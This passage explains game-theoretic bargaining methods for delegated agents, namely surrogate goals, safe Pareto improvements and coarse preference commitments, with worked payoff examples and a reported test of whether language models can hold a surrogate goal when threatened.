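A helper and a hinderer may be watching Ben at the same time. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), the same three researchers show that an agent can plan for both if it knows what each can see and already knows. For example, if only the helper knows that Ben always wears a certain coat to the coast, Ben can tell the helper where he is going by putting it on.

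### Sending an agent with a different goal

Ben could instead act through an agent with a different goal. Suppose he wants {1,2} and the agent's goal is {3,4}. If Ana hinders whoever she is dealing with, she will bring about state 1 or 2, which is what Ben wanted. But if she knows that Ben sent the agent and wants him to fail, she will choose state 3 or 4, and his own agent will help her.

This trick works only if Ana knows the agent's goal and either doesn't know Ben's or doesn't care about it. Changing his own goal to {3,4} wouldn't help Ben either, because he would then count states 1 and 2 as failures.

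A *surrogate goal* is an extra, harmless goal that a person gives their agent so that others will aim threats at it instead of at something the person cares about. Using one doesn't require misleading anyone. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two business owners, whom we can call Ana and Ben. Ana wants Ben to leave the local market, and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business if he doesn't. Ben tells his agent to care as much about Ana burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements, so she can now threaten to burn the money instead.

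| | Ana threatens to advertise | Ana threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | Ben leaves the market | Ben leaves the market |
| The agent refuses and Ana carries out the threat | Ana loses $100 and Ben's business suffers | Ana loses $100 and Ben loses nothing |

Ana has the same chance of getting the market either way, so she has no reason to object. She would have been worse off if Ben had instead committed his agent never to give in to threats. Ben also doesn't have to estimate how likely she was to threaten him, as he would if he wanted to pay her not to.

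Unlike hiding a goal, which stops working once Ana learns the goal, a surrogate goal works only if she knows about it and believes the agent will act on it. It also protects Ben only from the harm of threats that Ana carries out. Baumann points out that Ben's agent may still give things away under threat, which may make the person threatening it more powerful.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Both sides of a conflict can adopt altered goals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries want the same desert because it contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can overrun one without, so both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

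The parliaments can do better by telling both commissions not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The table gives the first country's payoff, then the second's.

| What the commissions decide | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on without armies | The countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
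| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The second and third columns are identical, so the commissions should make the same demands as before. But if those demands clash, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3.

Let Γ be the original game, Γ′ the altered one, and Π(Γ) the outcome when the representatives play Γ. If u gives the original players' real payoffs, Γ′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on Γ if

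u(Π(Γ′)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player, with certainty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives. First, the representatives never choose a move if another is better whatever the other side does, and removing such moves from the game doesn't affect their choices. Second, if two games have no such moves and differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs, the representatives play them in the same way.

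The parliaments don't need to predict what the commissions will do. In one equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability ¼, so the chance of war is 1 in 16. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If one country would always have backed down, they leave both countries' payoffs unchanged.

The commissions must really treat a clash as a disaster. If they acted on the countries' real payoffs without armies, demanding the desert would always be the better move. Both would demand it and both countries would get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since otherwise a country could tell its commission to raise an army and invade. This requires each side to be able to see the other's instructions. Neither country then gains by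 deviating, provided that the original game would have given each at least what it could secure on its own.

Sometimes only one player has to change their representative's goal. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots with different owners share a resource. The first robot always does best by stealing from the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows them both down. The robots also have to choose between two projects, and each owner prefers a different one. The first owner can forbid their robot to steal but have it value each combination of projects as before. The second robot then relaxes its guard, and the owners' payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 if both robots choose the first project, and from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3 if both choose the second.

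Oesterheld and Conitzer show that finding improvements of this kind is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known that works for every game. The problem becomes easier if the representatives can play with meaningless tokens and the players agree in advance on the outcome of each combination. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between players to these token games. In their version of chicken, two drivers get −9 each if neither swerves and 3 each if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If each driver expects the other to swerve, they won't agree to toss a coin for who goes first. But one player has an extra move, too unattractive to use in ordinary play, that leads to payoffs of 8 and 0. By using that move and sharing the proceeds, they can replace every payoff v with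 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver then gets −2 instead of −9 in a crash, a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, and the driver who expected 5 still gets 5. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements considerably more common.

These methods were first designed for players who can't say how likely each outcome is. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends them to players who can. Each player submits a program that bargains as it would have anyway, but if the result is wasteful and both programs allow it, they switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

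### Will the rival go along with it?

Ana may ignore the surrogate goal. If Ben's agent responds the same way to both threats, she has no reason to prefer burning money, and she may attack his business out of habit. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against Ben's original goal. But if Ana hasn't noticed the surrogate goal, or doesn't understand it, the agent will resist her ordinary threats more often than Ben would have wanted.

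It may also be hard to choose a surrogate that is equally attractive to Ana. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, points out that she may have private information about what each threat would cost her. If she can get the advertisements for $50, a surrogate that costs her $100 will be less attractive.

A more serious difficulty is that Ben has a reason to cheat. Suppose leaving the market would cost him 10 and the advertisements would cost him 30. If Ana is certain to carry out her threats, his agent should give in to a threat to advertise. But he loses nothing if she burns her money, so he would like his agent to refuse when she threatens that instead. If she expects this, she will go back to threatening to advertise. The surrogate goal therefore protects Ben only if he can commit his agent to giving in as often as it would have before,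 and can show Ana that he has done so.

An agent can make such commitments believable by using promises that others can check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises whose breach would be visible to anyone watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain moves. A promise about how seriously an agent takes a threat is harder to check, because one refusal doesn't show that the agent would have given in to a different threat.

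Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can hold a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They wanted models to respond to the threat to burn money exactly as they had responded to the ordinary threat, and to keep refusing the pointless one.

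Simply explaining the surrogate goal to a model worked much less well than two other methods. One was to train the model further on suitable responses. In the other, the model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the new version without seeing the original. Oesterheld and colleagues kept these steps separate because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in, much as Ben was tempted to cheat. This three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The further training used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so these results may not reflect how well current models would do.

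All this assumes that Ana makes threats to get something. If she is a hinderer, the effect of a surrogate goal depends on whose failure she wants. If she wants Ben's agent to fail, burning money may satisfy her as much as advertising would, though she may do both if she can afford it. If she wants Ben himself to fail, she will ignore the surrogate goal, because he doesn't mind her burning her money.

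### Committing to coarser preferences

An agent can also change its goal by ignoring some differences between outcomes. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) gives the example of a car buyer who treats prices of $20,000 and $22,000 as equally bad, and both as worse than $16,000, hoping for an offer of around $16,000.

They also show how such commitments can solve a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ana and Ben get 10 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 11 and the other gets 0. If both treat all payoffs of 10 or more as equal, neither has a reason to defect against someone who cooperates. If Ana secretly went back to caring about the difference between 10 and 11, she could defect and gain 1. But if Ben can see the change, he will defect too, and she will get 1 instead of 10. Halpern and colleagues show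 that their results still hold if players are likely but not certain to notice such a change. If players almost never notice, the commitments achieve nothing beyond the ordinary equilibria.

Unlike a safe Pareto improvement, a commitment of this kind can leave the other player worse off. In Halpern and colleagues' games where each player's action affects the other in a consistent direction, players treat each other better when both coarsen their preferences. But if only one does, and the actions are strategic substitutes, the commitment works as a threat, and that player treats the other worse.

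Halpern and colleagues also prove that coarsening gains a player nothing in a zero-sum game, because any commitment that helped one player would hurt the other, who could ignore it. Safe Pareto improvements are also impossible in such games. An interaction with a pure hinderer is zero-sum, so if Ana knows what Ben really wants and cares only about his failure, neither method can help him. Hiding his goal from her can still help, as it did earlier when it raised his chance of success from 0 to ⅓.
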